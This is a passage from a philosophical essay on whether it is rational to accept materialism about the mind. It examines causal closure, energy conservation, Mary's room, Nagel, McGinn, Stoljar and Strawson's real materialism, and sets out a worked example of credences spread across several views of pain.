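1. It is rational to let the methods of natural science guide our beliefs about what exists.
2. Those methods lead to a materialist picture of the world.
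3. So it is rational to believe materialism.

If this argument works, the dualist in the pain laboratory already accepts the methods that should have made him a materialist.

### From trusting science to trusting materialism

Stoljar notes that few people openly refuse to let science guide their beliefs about what exists. But someone who accepts that guidance may still wonder how much confidence science gives her in a claim about the nature of everything.

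The philosopher Nina Emery has argued that anyone who takes science as a guide should have the same attitude to science and to metaphysics. Arroyo and Morganti (2025), in *Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis*, reconstruct her argument as follows. Metaphysicians should not contradict science, and the only good reason for this rule is that scientists have the best methods. So metaphysicians should use those methods too. Both groups are then trying to find out what the world is like in the same way, so anyone who believes that the best scientific theories are true should believe the same of the best metaphysical theories.

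Arroyo and Morganti reject the last step. They point out that even within science, electrons deserve more confidence than strings, the tiny objects of an untested theory in physics. They think the best reasons for believing a scientific theory are that it predicts new phenomena and that people can manipulate the things it describes, and that metaphysical theories usually offer neither. For example, physicists can predict very accurately how electrons behave, but no experiment shows whether each electron is an individual with its own identity. To decide, philosophers have to appeal to simplicity and similar virtues, which Arroyo and Morganti do not think are reliable signs of truth. They think philosophers can use metaphysical theories to improve their understanding without believing them.

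A materialist believes that no separate mental force moves a person's neurons, and physiologists can look for such a force. She also believes that pain is a brain process, and not something extra that the process produces according to a law. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this second claim. She may have to rely on the simplicity of her view, as scientists do when they draw a smooth curve through their data instead of a wiggly one. Even so, a person can trust neuroscience completely and have much less confidence in materialism.

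There is also some doubt about whether the methods of science lead to materialism. Stoljar claims only that materialism is currently the most likely view. He also warns that educated people live in an overwhelmingly materialist culture, so they may accept weaker arguments for materialism than they would accept against it. The success of research that looks for physical explanations, which Ney emphasises, is some evidence for materialism. But a textbook can describe the ions and membranes of nerve cells without claiming that there is nothing else in the head, and materialists need a reason for that further claim.

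### The argument from causal closure

Her usual reason has to do with causes. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, reports that a growing number of authors consider this the best argument for materialism, or even the only one. A version based on David Papineau's goes as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
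3. These effects do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So mental events are physical, or depend wholly on the physical.

Suppose the plate gets too hot and the volunteer snatches her arm away. Signals in her nerves make her muscles contract. Those signals come from activity in her brain, which has earlier physical causes. If her pain also made her move, and the movement did not have two separate causes, the pain must be part of this physical sequence.

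Causal closure is the claim that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, adds that the physical cause must be immediate. Without this condition, the claim would allow the volunteer's brain to act on her soul and her soul to then move her arm. Some quantum events have no sufficient cause, but Papineau holds that earlier physical conditions still fix their probabilities, so a mind that made such an event more likely would also violate closure. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several other formulations.

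Most subjects are not closed in this way. In biology, a meteorite helped to kill the dinosaurs, and in psychology, sitting on a thumbtack causes pain, though neither cause belongs to the subject itself. Closure does not imply that everything is physical. It allows for spirits that never affect anything, and it gives no reason to think that numbers are physical, since they do not seem to affect anything either.

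The rule against two independent causes is a form of the exclusion principle. Kim's objection to non-reductive materialists relies on a similar principle. These materialists can reply that the pain is not independent of the brain process, because once the brain process occurs, nothing more is needed for the pain.

Some of them go further and say that the pain moves the arm and the exact pattern of firing does not. The encyclopedia's entry on naturalism compares this to a pigeon that pecks at tiles of any shade of red. If a tile is crimson, the pigeon pecks because the tile is red, not because it is crimson. Similarly, the volunteer would still have pulled her arm away if a slightly different pattern had been responsible for her pain. But if the pain is the cause and the pattern is not, closure seems to be false, and the materialist can no longer use it as a premise. The entry suggests restating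 closure as the claim that earlier physical conditions determine what happens, or how probable it is, whether or not we call those conditions the cause.

### Conservation laws and nerve cells

People often defend closure by saying that a non-physical mind would have to create energy. Papineau thinks the conservation laws alone have usually not been enough to establish closure.

Descartes believed that the total quantity of motion in the world stays the same, and he measured it by multiplying each body's mass by its speed. A car that goes round a bend at a steady speed keeps the same quantity of motion, although its direction changes. A mind could therefore redirect particles in the brain without breaking Descartes's law. Leibniz noticed this and replaced the law with two others, the conservation of kinetic energy and the conservation of momentum, which depends on direction. Because he also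 thought that bodies act only by impact, his physics did not allow the mind to move anything. Rather than become a materialist, he concluded that God had arranged minds and bodies to run in step without affecting each other.

Newton's physics made room for the mind again because it allowed forces and did not limit how many kinds there were. His followers added to gravity magnetic and chemical forces, vital forces in living things, and mental forces in creatures with minds.

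By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that every force conserves the sum of kinetic energy and potential energy, such as the energy stored in a stretched spring or a raised weight. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz used this to argue against vital forces. If a vital force could switch off a stone's weight, someone could repeatedly lift the stone without using energy, switch the weight back on and use the fall to do work. But a mental force could obey the law by storing energy and later releasing the same amount, and many Victorians believed in "nervous energy" of this kind.

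On Papineau's account, the decisive evidence came from physiology. During the twentieth century, researchers learned a great deal about nerve cells and the chemistry inside cells, and found nothing that required a special mental or vital force. By the 1950s few scientists believed in such forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for materialism that relied on closure.

Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, reach a similar conclusion about where the evidence must come from. They rely on Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that, roughly, energy is conserved if and only if the laws of physics are the same at all times. If a mind pushes on a neuron at noon and leaves it alone at one o'clock, the laws governing the neuron differ between those times, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its energy to be conserved at noon.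 Anyone who insists that energy is always conserved in brains is therefore assuming that no mind acts on them.

Cucu and Pitts are just as critical of dualists who say that the mind only moves energy around. In modern physics energy is conserved locally, so the amount in any region changes only when energy crosses the region's boundary. A mind that moved energy from one place to another without anything passing between them would still break this law. In their view, interactionists, who think that the mind acts on the brain, should accept that energy is not conserved where it does so. A good objection to interactionism has to come from studying brains.

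*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes a non-physical cause that would not disturb any physical law. A cue ball sends another ball towards a pocket. A ghostly substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop the ball, but a second ghostly substance stops the ectoplasm, and the ball goes in. Without the second substance the ball would have stopped, yet that substance gives the ball no energy. Some philosophers deny that preventing an obstacle counts as causing the result. If it does count, closure could be false in a world where every physical event happened exactly as it does here. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that closure does not follow from the laws of physics alone.

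The case for causal closure is inductive. Researchers have found physical causes for a great many physical events, and they infer that the rest have them too. This is fairly good evidence, because a mental force strong enough to move an arm would have to act somewhere, and the parts of the nervous system that physiologists understand best show no sign of one. But Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, thinks there is virtually no direct evidence about whether known physics fully describes conscious beings. No one has tracked every ion in a living brain, so a small enough effect could have escaped notice. Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, argues that we understand physics much better than consciousness, so we should be sceptical of proposals to change the laws of physics to accommodate it. This seems right as long as nobody has found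 an anomaly.

### How a dualist can answer

Epiphenomenalists accept closure but deny that the volunteer moves because it hurts. This is hard to believe, and critics add that if pain has no effects, her report of pain is no evidence that she is in pain. Epiphenomenalists can answer that a falling barometer is evidence of rain, although the rain did not make it fall, because both have the same cause. But people learned to trust barometers by looking at the rain, and nobody can look at another person's pain. Epiphenomenalists can check the connection between pain and reports of it only in their own case, and even there, on their view, the pain does not cause their belief in the connection.

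The American psychologist William James observed that burns usually hurt and eating usually feels good. If feelings had no effects, he argued, it would be a strange coincidence that they match what harms and helps us. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) uses his argument to make a case for new physical laws connected with consciousness. But materialists can accept the argument too. If pain is a brain process, it has effects, and natural selection could have shaped it without new laws.

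Other dualists say that the pain and the brain process are each sufficient to move the arm. Two sufficient causes can coincide, as when a bullet and a bolt of lightning hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him. But this would have to happen every time anyone acted on a feeling, and Papineau sees no plausible mechanism that would make the two causes always occur together. A dualist could appeal to his laws, according to which that brain process always produces that pain. This explains why the two occur together, but the arm would have moved without the pain, so it is not clear why he should say that the pain moved it.

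Interactionists deny closure. Their position is the most natural one for a dualist, since it lets pain cause what it seems to cause, but it is also the easiest to refute. They expect some events in the brain to lack sufficient physical causes, and so far nobody has found such an event.

The closure argument has less force against panpsychists. Many of them follow Russell in thinking that physics describes only what matter does, and they add that experience is what matter is like in itself. Goff's *What physicists get wrong about consciousness* therefore presents panpsychism as an interpretation of physics, not a rival to it. According to Conscience and Consciousness' *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), Carroll conceded that, if panpsychism is true, consciousness underlies a person's behaviour as a computer's hardware underlies what the computer does. Carroll still doubts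 that mental properties would explain anything if they didn't change the laws of physics. Simpson's *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (2024) argues against him that the cosmos as a whole could have mental properties that explain why it follows those laws.

### Why correlations do not settle it

Brain scans may seem to support materialism more directly. Suppose the researchers in the pain laboratory find a group of neurons that fires 20 times a second when volunteers rate their pain at 2, 50 times when they rate it at 5, and 70 times when they rate it at 7. When a painkiller lowers one volunteer's rating from 7 to 4, the firing drops from 70 to 40 times a second.

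An identity theorist expects this because she thinks the pain is the firing, so one cannot get stronger without the other. A dualist who believes in laws of nature connecting brain and mind expects it because he thinks faster firing produces stronger pain. A panpsychist thinks the particles in the neurons have very simple experiences, which combine into a stronger pain when the neurons fire faster. All three expect the painkiller to work as it did. They would also expect the volunteer to feel pain if a surgeon made the neurons fire with an electrode.

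Dualism, identity theory and panpsychism imply only that there is some regular connection between the firing and the pain, so none of them could have predicted the numbers. If the pain ratings had risen more slowly than the firing, the dualist would have written a different law, the identity theorist would have identified the strength of the pain with a different property of the firing, and the panpsychist would have changed the account of how simple experiences combine. The discovery does count against the view, which nobody in the laboratory holds, that pain has nothing to do with the brain.

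*Quanta and Qualia* (2016) gives a general reason why more data of this kind would not help. If a complete physical theory describes everything a person's body does without mentioning consciousness, the body will do the same things, including pressing 7, whatever the person's experience is like, and even if they have none.

A finding that consciousness changes what matter does could separate the theories. For example, the researchers might find unexplained movements of ions like those in the year-3000 case, but only when a volunteer is in pain. If they could rule out an unknown physical cause, the result would favour interactionism over the identity theory, epiphenomenalism and the kind of panpsychism that leaves physics unchanged. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* mentions a proposal to look for deviations from quantum theory on a quantum computer. If researchers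 kept looking and found nothing, interactionism would become less likely, but the relative likelihood of the other three views would not change.

A materialist needs something besides the data to choose among those three. Smart appealed to simplicity, because the identity theorist needs no extra laws to connect pain with the brain. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* suggests that the closure argument may depend on simplicity too. That argument cannot show that causation itself is physical, because it applies to causes and causation is not one of them. A materialist who uses simplicity to argue that causation is physical could argue in the same way that pain is physical, without the closure argument.

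Simplicity is probably the best scientific argument for preferring materialism to a dualism that makes the same predictions. However, it only counts in favour of a theory that leaves nothing out, and dualists think they can show that materialism leaves out experience.

### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument is the best-known attempt to show this. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned everything that physical science can teach about how people see colour. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. The argument runs:

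1. Before she leaves, Mary knows everything physical about other people.
2. She does not know everything about them, because when she leaves she learns what it is like for them to see red.
3. So there are truths about people that are not physical.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new truth but gains abilities, as someone does when learning to ride a bicycle. She can now recognise, remember and imagine red. She does gain these abilities, but she also seems to learn something she could be wrong about. She might look at a tomato and think, "So this is what other people see", and she would be mistaken if someone had secretly painted it blue.

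Other materialists say that the physical facts guarantee what it is like to see red, but that nobody can know this without having had the experience. They often compare this to the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, which people could not have made just by thinking about the word "water". Jackson and Chalmers object that someone who knew all the physical facts, including which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain, could work out that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision and still cannot work out what red looks like. These materialists therefore have to hold either that experience is a special case or that the usual account of water is wrong.

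A third reply distinguishes what physical science describes from what physical things are like in themselves. Mary may learn from her books that electrons repel one another without learning what an electron is in itself. If experience depends on those missing facts, she does not know everything about physical objects, and her ignorance does not refute materialism. This reply seems to imply that no physics book contains the crucial facts. If those facts turn out to be mental, a materialist who accepts the reply is also a panpsychist.

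None of these replies is clearly right, but materialists need only one to be right. The argument from simplicity gives them some reason to think that one is, as long as they do not also use it to dismiss what Mary seems to learn.

### Whether Mary is also a problem for dualists

Stoljar thinks it would be a confusion for a dualist to use Mary to reject the claim that scientific methods lead to materialism. If the knowledge argument succeeds, he says, it shows that every view compatible with methodological naturalism is false, not just materialism. He takes from Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams the idea that scientific inquiry always produces an objective description, which does not depend on any particular point of view. If Mary's case shows that experience has no place in the world as objectively described, then experience has no place in any scientific theory, including a dualist one.

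This point has some merit. Chalmers's naturalistic dualism adds basic laws of experience to physics. Suppose he discovers all those laws and sends Mary a book about them. She reads that a certain pattern of firing produces an experience called red, and that it resembles orange more than green. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red. As Lewis pointed out, no lessons on any subject would tell her.

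DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, similarly argue that Chalmers gives a third-person picture of the world, just as materialists do. They quote Nagel's remark that it is as hard to find a place in the objective world for a mental substance with subjective properties as for a physical substance with them. They explore whether some facts are irreducibly first-person. For List as he writes, "I am seeing a beige computer screen" might state such a fact. It would differ from the fact, available to everyone, that List is seeing one. But they think accepting such facts would challenge the assumption that science describes a single objective world.

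A naturalistic dualist can disagree with Stoljar. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can learn from a medical textbook that kidney stones are extremely painful, but not what the pain is like. The dualist can say that his own book treats red in the same way. It states that the experience exists and when it occurs, which is all he asks of a theory. He objected to physics because it does not do even that. Mary's way of learning about red is not unscientific either, since she learns by looking, and scientists also depend on observation.

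Stoljar's conclusion therefore follows only if a scientific theory has to convey everything there is to know about experience. Methodological naturalism, as a policy for studying the mind, does not require this.

But this defence makes Mary less useful to the dualist. If his own book can be complete without teaching her what red is like, the fact that she did not learn this from her physics books does not prove that they left anything out. A materialist can say that the books did describe the experience, as a pattern of neurons firing. To answer the materialist, the dualist has to show that a description of the firing is not already a description of the experience, and Mary's surprise alone does not show this.

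## How much a materialist can leave undecided

The materialist in the pain laboratory has a similar problem. She thinks a good enough description of the neurons already describes the pain, but she cannot explain how it could. Some philosophers admit that they cannot explain it either, and have tried to work out what a person can still believe.

### The caterpillar in the safe

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that materialism might be true even though nobody yet understands how. Scientists usually find out what a thing is by relying less on how it appears to human senses. A Martian without eyes could learn that lightning is an electrical discharge, because the discharge does not depend on how it looks to anyone. But a bat's experience of hunting by echo is how things are for the bat, so a description that leaves out the bat's point of view seems to leave out the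 experience.

This is a problem for Smart's comparison between pain and lightning. A physicist can set aside how the flash looks as something the discharge produces in people who see it, but a materialist can't set aside the painfulness of a pain in the same way, because that is what a materialist has to explain.

Nagel left open the possibility that materialism is true. He thought people today are in the position of an early Greek philosopher, such as Thales, hearing that matter is energy. Thales would have known what "is" means, but he lacked the physics to understand how the statement could be true.

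Nagel also thought that people can have evidence for something they do not understand. Suppose a man who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and opens it weeks later to find a butterfly. If he knows the safe stayed shut, he has reason to believe the butterfly used to be the caterpillar, though he has no idea how. In 1974 Nagel believed that we have some reason of this sort to think sensations are physical processes.

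Nagel's caterpillar example is a good one, but he adds in brackets that a tiny winged parasite might have eaten the caterpillar and grown into the butterfly. The locked door shows only that nothing came in from outside, and the evidence about brains has the same limitation. Physiologists have found no outside force at work in nerve cells, but a dualist who thinks the brain itself produces pain, as something distinct from the firing of those cells, would not expect them to find one.

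Nagel has since moved away from materialism. In the preface to a 2024 reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, he disagrees with people who think that consciousness fits into a materialist view of the world. He believes the existence of consciousness shows that the physical sciences describe nature incompletely, and he wants scientists to develop new kinds of theory that would include it. He was never a good example of a convinced materialist, but his change of mind shows that someone can go from not seeing how materialism could be true to thinking it isn't, without any new experiment.

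### McGinn's unknowable property

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argues that humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He believes some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness. He compares this with the origin of life. Nobody supposes that living things came from lifeless matter by a miracle, so there must be a natural explanation, whether or not anyone can find it. But he thinks people cannot form a concept of P, much as monkeys cannot form the concept of an electron. He calls this "cognitive closure".

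McGinn considers two places where people might look for P. Someone who attends to her own pain learns what it is like but not how it depends on her brain. Someone who looks at a brain sees things spread out in space. Scientists often explain what they see by introducing more things of the same general sort, such as molecules, which they can think of as very small objects. McGinn believes that nothing of that sort could explain a pain. He thinks that even if scientists formed their concepts more freely, they would introduce only what they needed to explain their physical data, and that they need neither consciousness nor P to do so.

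Researchers have more than physical data, which is a problem for this argument. In the laboratory, they have the ratings as well as the recordings, and they know from their own burns what a bad pain is like. They could introduce a new concept to explain why the pain and the firing go together, which is what P is supposed to do. They may never succeed, but McGinn has not shown that they cannot. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, also dispute his conclusion, which he extends to free will and the self.

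Stoljar makes a simpler objection in *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*. To know that P is beyond us, McGinn would have to know where the limits of human knowledge are and that P lies outside them, and he seems to know neither. McGinn himself grants that Locke was apparently wrong to think that people could never understand the nature of matter, which is a warning against McGinn's own pessimism.

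McGinn leaves less undecided than Huxley, who thought nobody could find out whether materialism is true. McGinn is sure that some natural property, P, links the brain to the mind, and doubts only that anyone can find out what it is. He calls his approach "naturalistic but not constructive", but it is less clear whether it is materialist. By his own account, nobody needs P to explain any physical event, so P would not appear even in a finished physics. Anyone who defines the physical by physics would have to call P non-physical. But if "physical" means "not fundamentally mental", P could well be physical, especially as McGinn does not think that panpsychism solves the problem.

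### Stoljar's missing facts

Stoljar also thinks that we are ignorant, but he does not say that we always will be. He uses our ignorance to answer the argument from zombies. Its premises are that we can conceive of a world with all the same physical facts as ours but without some of the experiences, and that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible. Its conclusion is that the physical facts do not guarantee the experiences.

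Stoljar supposes that there is a type of physical fact that matters for consciousness and that nobody knows about. He calls this the ignorance hypothesis. If it is true, the phrase "all the same physical facts" has two readings, and the argument fails on both.

Suppose a man who has never heard of yeast says he can imagine dough that has all the ingredients of bread dough but never rises. If "all the ingredients" includes yeast, he has failed to imagine such dough, because he left the yeast out. If it means only the ingredients he knows about, he has imagined something possible, but this does not show that bread needs something supernatural to rise. Similarly, a philosopher who imagines a zombie has either left out the unknown facts or shown only that pain does not follow from the known ones.

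Stoljar relies heavily on this reply. According to *Ignorance and Imagination*, a review of his 2006 book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that materialism would face a serious problem if zombies were really conceivable, but he thinks they only seem conceivable. Closer to Truth's *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism* reports that he was still defending this answer in 2023, summing it up as "we are missing something".

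The missing facts have to be of a new type. If they were just more details of a familiar kind, such as the firing rates of neurons that nobody has recorded yet, a philosopher could include them in the description and imagine the zombie as easily as before. David Lewis thought there was little room for anything new, because a brain is ordinary matter under mild conditions, which physicists understand very well.

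Stoljar replies that we understand some features of the brain, such as how its mass depends on the mass of its parts, but we plainly do not understand how consciousness depends on the brain. Galen Strawson makes a similar reply in *Real Naturalism*. He says that for a materialist, experience is part of what ordinary matter does under mild conditions, so physicists can hardly understand such matter fully.

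Both replies are fair if materialism is true. A dualist would say that what we don't understand is a law connecting the brain with something else, in which case Lewis could be right about the matter. Stoljar's hypothesis gives materialists a way to resist the argument from zombies but, like Locke's suggestion that matter might think, it gives no one a reason to become a materialist.

### Strawson's real materialism

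Strawson made our ignorance of matter central to his position. He called it "agnostic materialism" in 1994 and later "real materialism". As Strawson (2002), in *Real materialism*, presents it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Experience is real.
2. Everything real is physical, apart from abstract things such as numbers, if they exist.
3. So experience is physical.
4. Physicists describe only the structure of physical things, and such a description leaves out what experience is like.
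5. So physical things have a nature that physicists do not describe.

Strawson adds that we know something of this nature in only one case, our own experience. When the volunteer's arm hurts, on his view, she is acquainted with part of what is happening in her brain as it really is. He accepts that her pain is just neurons firing, but he thinks there is much more to neurons than physicists and physiologists record.

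He defends the first step by pointing out that a person can be wrong about what is burning her, or whether anything is, but if it seems to her that she is in pain, she is already having an experience. He calls doubt about this "the most ridiculous claim ever made in philosophy". He also counts as deniers those who say that experience exists but that a description in wholly non-experiential terms could capture it. By that standard, Lewis would not have been a realist about experience, though he called himself one.

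Strawson thinks that having the pain is already knowing part of its nature. A materialist like Smart would disagree, since he thought that a report of pain leaves open what sort of thing the pain is. If Smart is right, an account of firing neurons might describe the pain completely, although no one would recognise the pain from it. Strawson is surely right that the volunteer cannot doubt that it hurts, but it does not obviously follow that she knows any part of what pain is in itself.

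Strawson takes the claim about structure from Bertrand Russell. Russell thought that physics is so mathematical because we know very little about the physical world and can find out only its mathematical properties.

Strawson gives an example of how little a purely mathematical description contains. Three numbers can specify the position of a fly in a room. Three numbers can also specify the mood of a creature with only three emotions, love, anger and despair, each of which varies in strength. Someone who had only the mathematics could not tell whether it described the fly's position or the creature's mood.

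He is less sure than Russell that we know nothing more. When he holds up his hands and considers the gap between them, he is inclined to think he knows something about what space is, beyond its mathematics, though he admits he became less confident of this after writing it. Stoljar objects that if structure means only logic and causes, Russell's claim is implausible. For example, we know that fish are pleasingly symmetrical, and this seems to be neither a logical nor a causal fact about them. Someone could broaden the word "structure" to cover such facts, but that would leave less outside structure that could explain consciousness.

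If Russell was roughly right, there is no known conflict between being a brain and having experiences. Strawson quotes the physicist Arthur Eddington, who said that physicists know atoms only through instrument readings. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that whatever lies behind the readings is unsuited to thought and then wonder where thought comes from.

In *Realistic Materialist Monism* (1999), a shorter statement of the view, Strawson concludes that nobody can know that materialism is true. He also thinks reasoning alone can't refute it, because we know too little about the physical to be sure that a physical duplicate of a person could lack experience.

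### How Strawson became a panpsychist

We would expect someone who does not know the inner nature of matter to leave open whether it is mental, and in 2002 Strawson more or less did. He assumed that a materialist believes in something non-experiential as well as in experience, since otherwise an idealist, who thinks everything is mental, would count as a materialist. But he also said that we do not really know enough to be sure that anything non-mental exists.

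By 2006, Strawson had decided that a materialist who takes experience seriously has to be a panpsychist, and he argues for this in *Realistic Monism* (Strawson, 2006). If the basic constituents of matter had no experience at all, experience would have to emerge when they came together in a brain. Philosophers often compare this to the way water is liquid although no single molecule is. Strawson replies that the comparison does not help, because nothing we know about particles without experience lets us see that together they will be in pain. We can see that water molecules together will make a liquid once we know that they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice.

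Strawson thinks that if one thing really emerges from another, something about the second must account for it, even if only God could understand how. He finds the idea that experience could come from something without any experience as absurd as the idea that things with a size could consist entirely of points without any. He concludes that at least some of the basic constituents of things must already have experience of some simple kind. He thinks it very likely that they all do, since it would be odd if nature were so deeply divided at its most basic level. He doesn't think that stones or tables themselves have experiences.

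He reports that this sounded crazy to him for a long time. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier reasoning. He had argued that we know too little about the non-experiential side of matter to say that it conflicts with experience, but now he claims to know enough about it to say that it could never produce experience. McGinn thinks we are ignorant in much the same way and also dislikes brute emergence, but he concludes that the brain has a property which makes its production of experience intelligible, though not to us.

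Strawson admits that he is relying on an intuition here. He also argues that we have no evidence for wholly non-experiential matter and so no need to believe in it. That is a reason to take panpsychism seriously, but it falls well short of showing that materialists must accept it. He grants that panpsychists have to explain how tiny subjects of experience could together make up one large one, a problem that William James raised in 1890.

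A person who accepts the position is no longer agnostic about matter, because they have an opinion about what electrons are like in themselves.

### Five things to be unsure about

A person who accepts a claim can leave open any question that the claim does not answer. Someone who believes her neighbour is at home, for example, can leave open which room he is in, but not whether he is in Paris. By this test, materialists can be undecided about a good deal, though probably not about everything Strawson's usage would allow.

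The mildest kind of agnosticism is about which brain process matters. A materialist researcher may not know whether a pain depends on how fast certain neurons fire or on whether they fire together. This kind of ignorance, which Smart shared, does not threaten materialism, because the thesis is not about any particular process. Researchers can reasonably hope to reduce it with ordinary experiments.

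She can also be undecided between identity and realisation. Pain might be a certain pattern of firing, or a role that one pattern plays in people and another plays in octopuses. The answer affects whether octopuses can be in pain, but on either view an exact physical duplicate of the volunteer would be in pain too. She cannot leave the relation between pain and firing completely open, however, because if she thinks pain might be something further that the firing produces by a law of nature, she is wondering whether dualism is true.

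Agnosticism about the inner nature of matter goes deeper, because materialists hold that everything depends on matter. Priestley was willing to leave open what matter is, and so are many materialists today. If physicists know only what charge does, a materialist can admit that she doesn't know what charge is in itself and still hold that pain depends wholly on things like charge. This is compatible with materialism provided that every account of charge she takes seriously is a physical one.

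McGinn and Stoljar both go a little further than this, because they think something unknown about the physical or natural world explains consciousness. Stoljar says that whether he is a materialist depends on how strict the standard is. He qualifies on a lenient standard, which requires only the belief that consciousness is not fundamental. He does not qualify on a strict and historically more accurate standard, which requires a definite theory of matter like that of the ancient atomists, but neither do Smart and Lewis. The lenient standard seems better for present-day views, since almost no one would count as a materialist on the strict one.

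The difficult case is agnosticism about fundamental mentality. Suppose a materialist says she has no idea whether electrons have some very simple feeling that doesn't derive from anything else. If materialism includes a ban on fundamental mentality, it implies that they don't. She then can't accept materialism while leaving that question open, so if she is undecided about electrons, she is undecided about materialism too.

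She can remain a materialist if she instead defines "physical" as whatever kind of thing rocks and chairs are. She can then say that electrons are physical and leave open whether they feel anything. Strawson uses the word this way, fixing its meaning by pointing at tables, chairs and experiences. In *Realistic Monism* he says that if it all turns out to involve experience, then that is what the physical is like. That use is legitimate, but a definition that excludes fundamental mentality fits better with what most materialists and dualists have been arguing about. Under that definition, someone who is agnostic about fundamental mentality is also agnostic about materialism.

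A cautious materialist can accept materialism while doubting every particular version of it. Such a person is easy to confuse with an agnostic working in the laboratory, but the agnostic is undecided about materialism itself and so does not accept it.

### A materialist who believes no version of materialism

Suppose the materialist gives each view of pain a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) for how confident she is in it. Philosophers call these numbers credences. The ones here are invented, but a reasonable person might have similar ones. The views exclude one another, so her credences add up to 1.

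| View of pain | Credence | Materialist if nothing mental is fundamental? | Materialist in Strawson's wide sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain is identical with a brain process | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Pain is a functional role that something physical plays | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| Pain has a physical basis of a kind nobody knows yet | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Pain is not physical (dualism) | 0.12 | No | No |
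| Pain derives from mentality that is basic to matter | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| Total for materialism | | 0.80 | 0.88 |

She gives her favourite version of materialism a probability of only 0.35, so she thinks each version is probably false. She still gives materialism 0.80, because it is true if any of the first three views is true. These probabilities are consistent, just as someone meeting a friend at the station can be fairly sure he is on one of the next three trains without expecting him on any particular one.

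A dualist who refutes the identity theory has therefore not refuted her materialism. If she became certain that the identity theory was false and kept the relative probabilities of the other views the same, materialism would have 0.50 of the remaining 0.70, or about 0.71. If she then gave up functional roles as well, materialism would fall to 0.15 out of 0.35, or about 0.43. She would no longer think it more likely than not, but she would still think it more likely than dualism, which would be at about 0.34.

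Adopting Strawson's wide sense of "physical" raises her figure from 0.80 to 0.88 without any new evidence, because it moves one row of the table under a different heading. Two people who agree about everything except the meaning of "physical" could therefore give materialism different probabilities, which is one reason to ask what someone means by the word before arguing about the number.

The 0.88 depends only on how Strawson uses the word "physical". If she also accepted his argument that experience cannot emerge from what has none, she would have to move most of the 0.80 into the bottom row. She would then be nearly certain that materialism is true in his sense and false in the other.

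### Whether this is an empty promise

A critic may say that someone who believes in "a physical basis of a kind nobody knows yet" has a promise instead of a theory. Stoljar illustrates this worry with a story about a man called Bill, who gathers people to hear his explanation of some natural phenomenon and then announces that he hasn't a clue.

Stoljar answers by separating the question of what explains consciousness from the question of whether the physical facts guarantee the facts about consciousness. He grants that he cannot fully answer the first, but nobody else has either, and he thinks his view gives part of an answer because it removes a reason for thinking that consciousness does not fit into the rest of nature. He can defend a yes to the second without knowing which physical facts do so. Similarly, a doctor can be confident, though possibly wrong, that an illness is an infection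 before anyone has identified the germ.

This seems right. A materialist who does not know how the brain produces pain still denies that souls exist, and denies that a physical duplicate of the volunteer could feel nothing. A dualist disagrees with her, so her thesis must have some content. But Nagel's example of matter and energy shows that it has little. She knows what her thesis excludes but has no idea what makes it true, so she should not claim to understand it the way she understands why water is liquid.

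A materialist can also go on promising a physical explanation for too long. When the materialist gave up identity and functional roles, she let her credence in materialism fall to 0.43. She could have moved the whole 0.65 she had assigned to them into the row for an unknown physical basis and stayed at 0.80. If she did that whenever a version failed, no argument against any version could lower her confidence in materialism, and the critic's complaint would be fair. To justify the move, she would need a positive reason to expect an unknown physical basis, such as physiologists' success in finding physical causes for bodily movements, and that reason would have to be strong enough to support the number.

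The charge of emptiness is harder for Strawson to answer. In *Realistic Monism* he admits that his use of "physical" is in a sense vacuous, because in our universe it covers everything that is real and not abstract. He offers to call his position "experiential-and-non-experiential ?-ism" instead. In *Real Naturalism* he says that his physicalism has plenty of substance, since he takes much of current physics to be true or nearly true, including the periodic table and the law of gravity. That is a real commitment, but a dualist scientist can share it, so it doesn't separate his view from dualism.

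### Whether anyone could tell it from dualism or panpsychism

If a materialist says that unknown facts about the brain explain pain, a dualist might agree, since he also believes in unknown facts, namely the laws that connect brains with pain. No experiment will show which of them is right.

They still disagree. She thinks that once the unknown facts are in place, a brain like the volunteer's could not exist without the pain. He thinks an identical brain could exist without the pain if the laws were different. They cannot settle this by experiment, so both have reason to be less confident, but that does not make their views the same. Dualists and identity theorists are in the same position, and few people conclude that the identity theory is dualism.

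A materialist who believes that pain has an unknown physical basis holds a view close to panpsychism. Both views say that matter has a nature that physicists have not described, and that pain depends on it. They may differ only on whether that nature is itself mental. If the materialist refuses to say whether it is, her position is the same as that of someone undecided between the two views, and she should probably call herself undecided.

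Even less separates Strawson from his rivals. In *Real materialism* he admits that people may find it hard to tell his view from idealism. He tries to distinguish the two by saying that matter must have some non-experiential side, but in the same essay he says that we do not know whether anything does.

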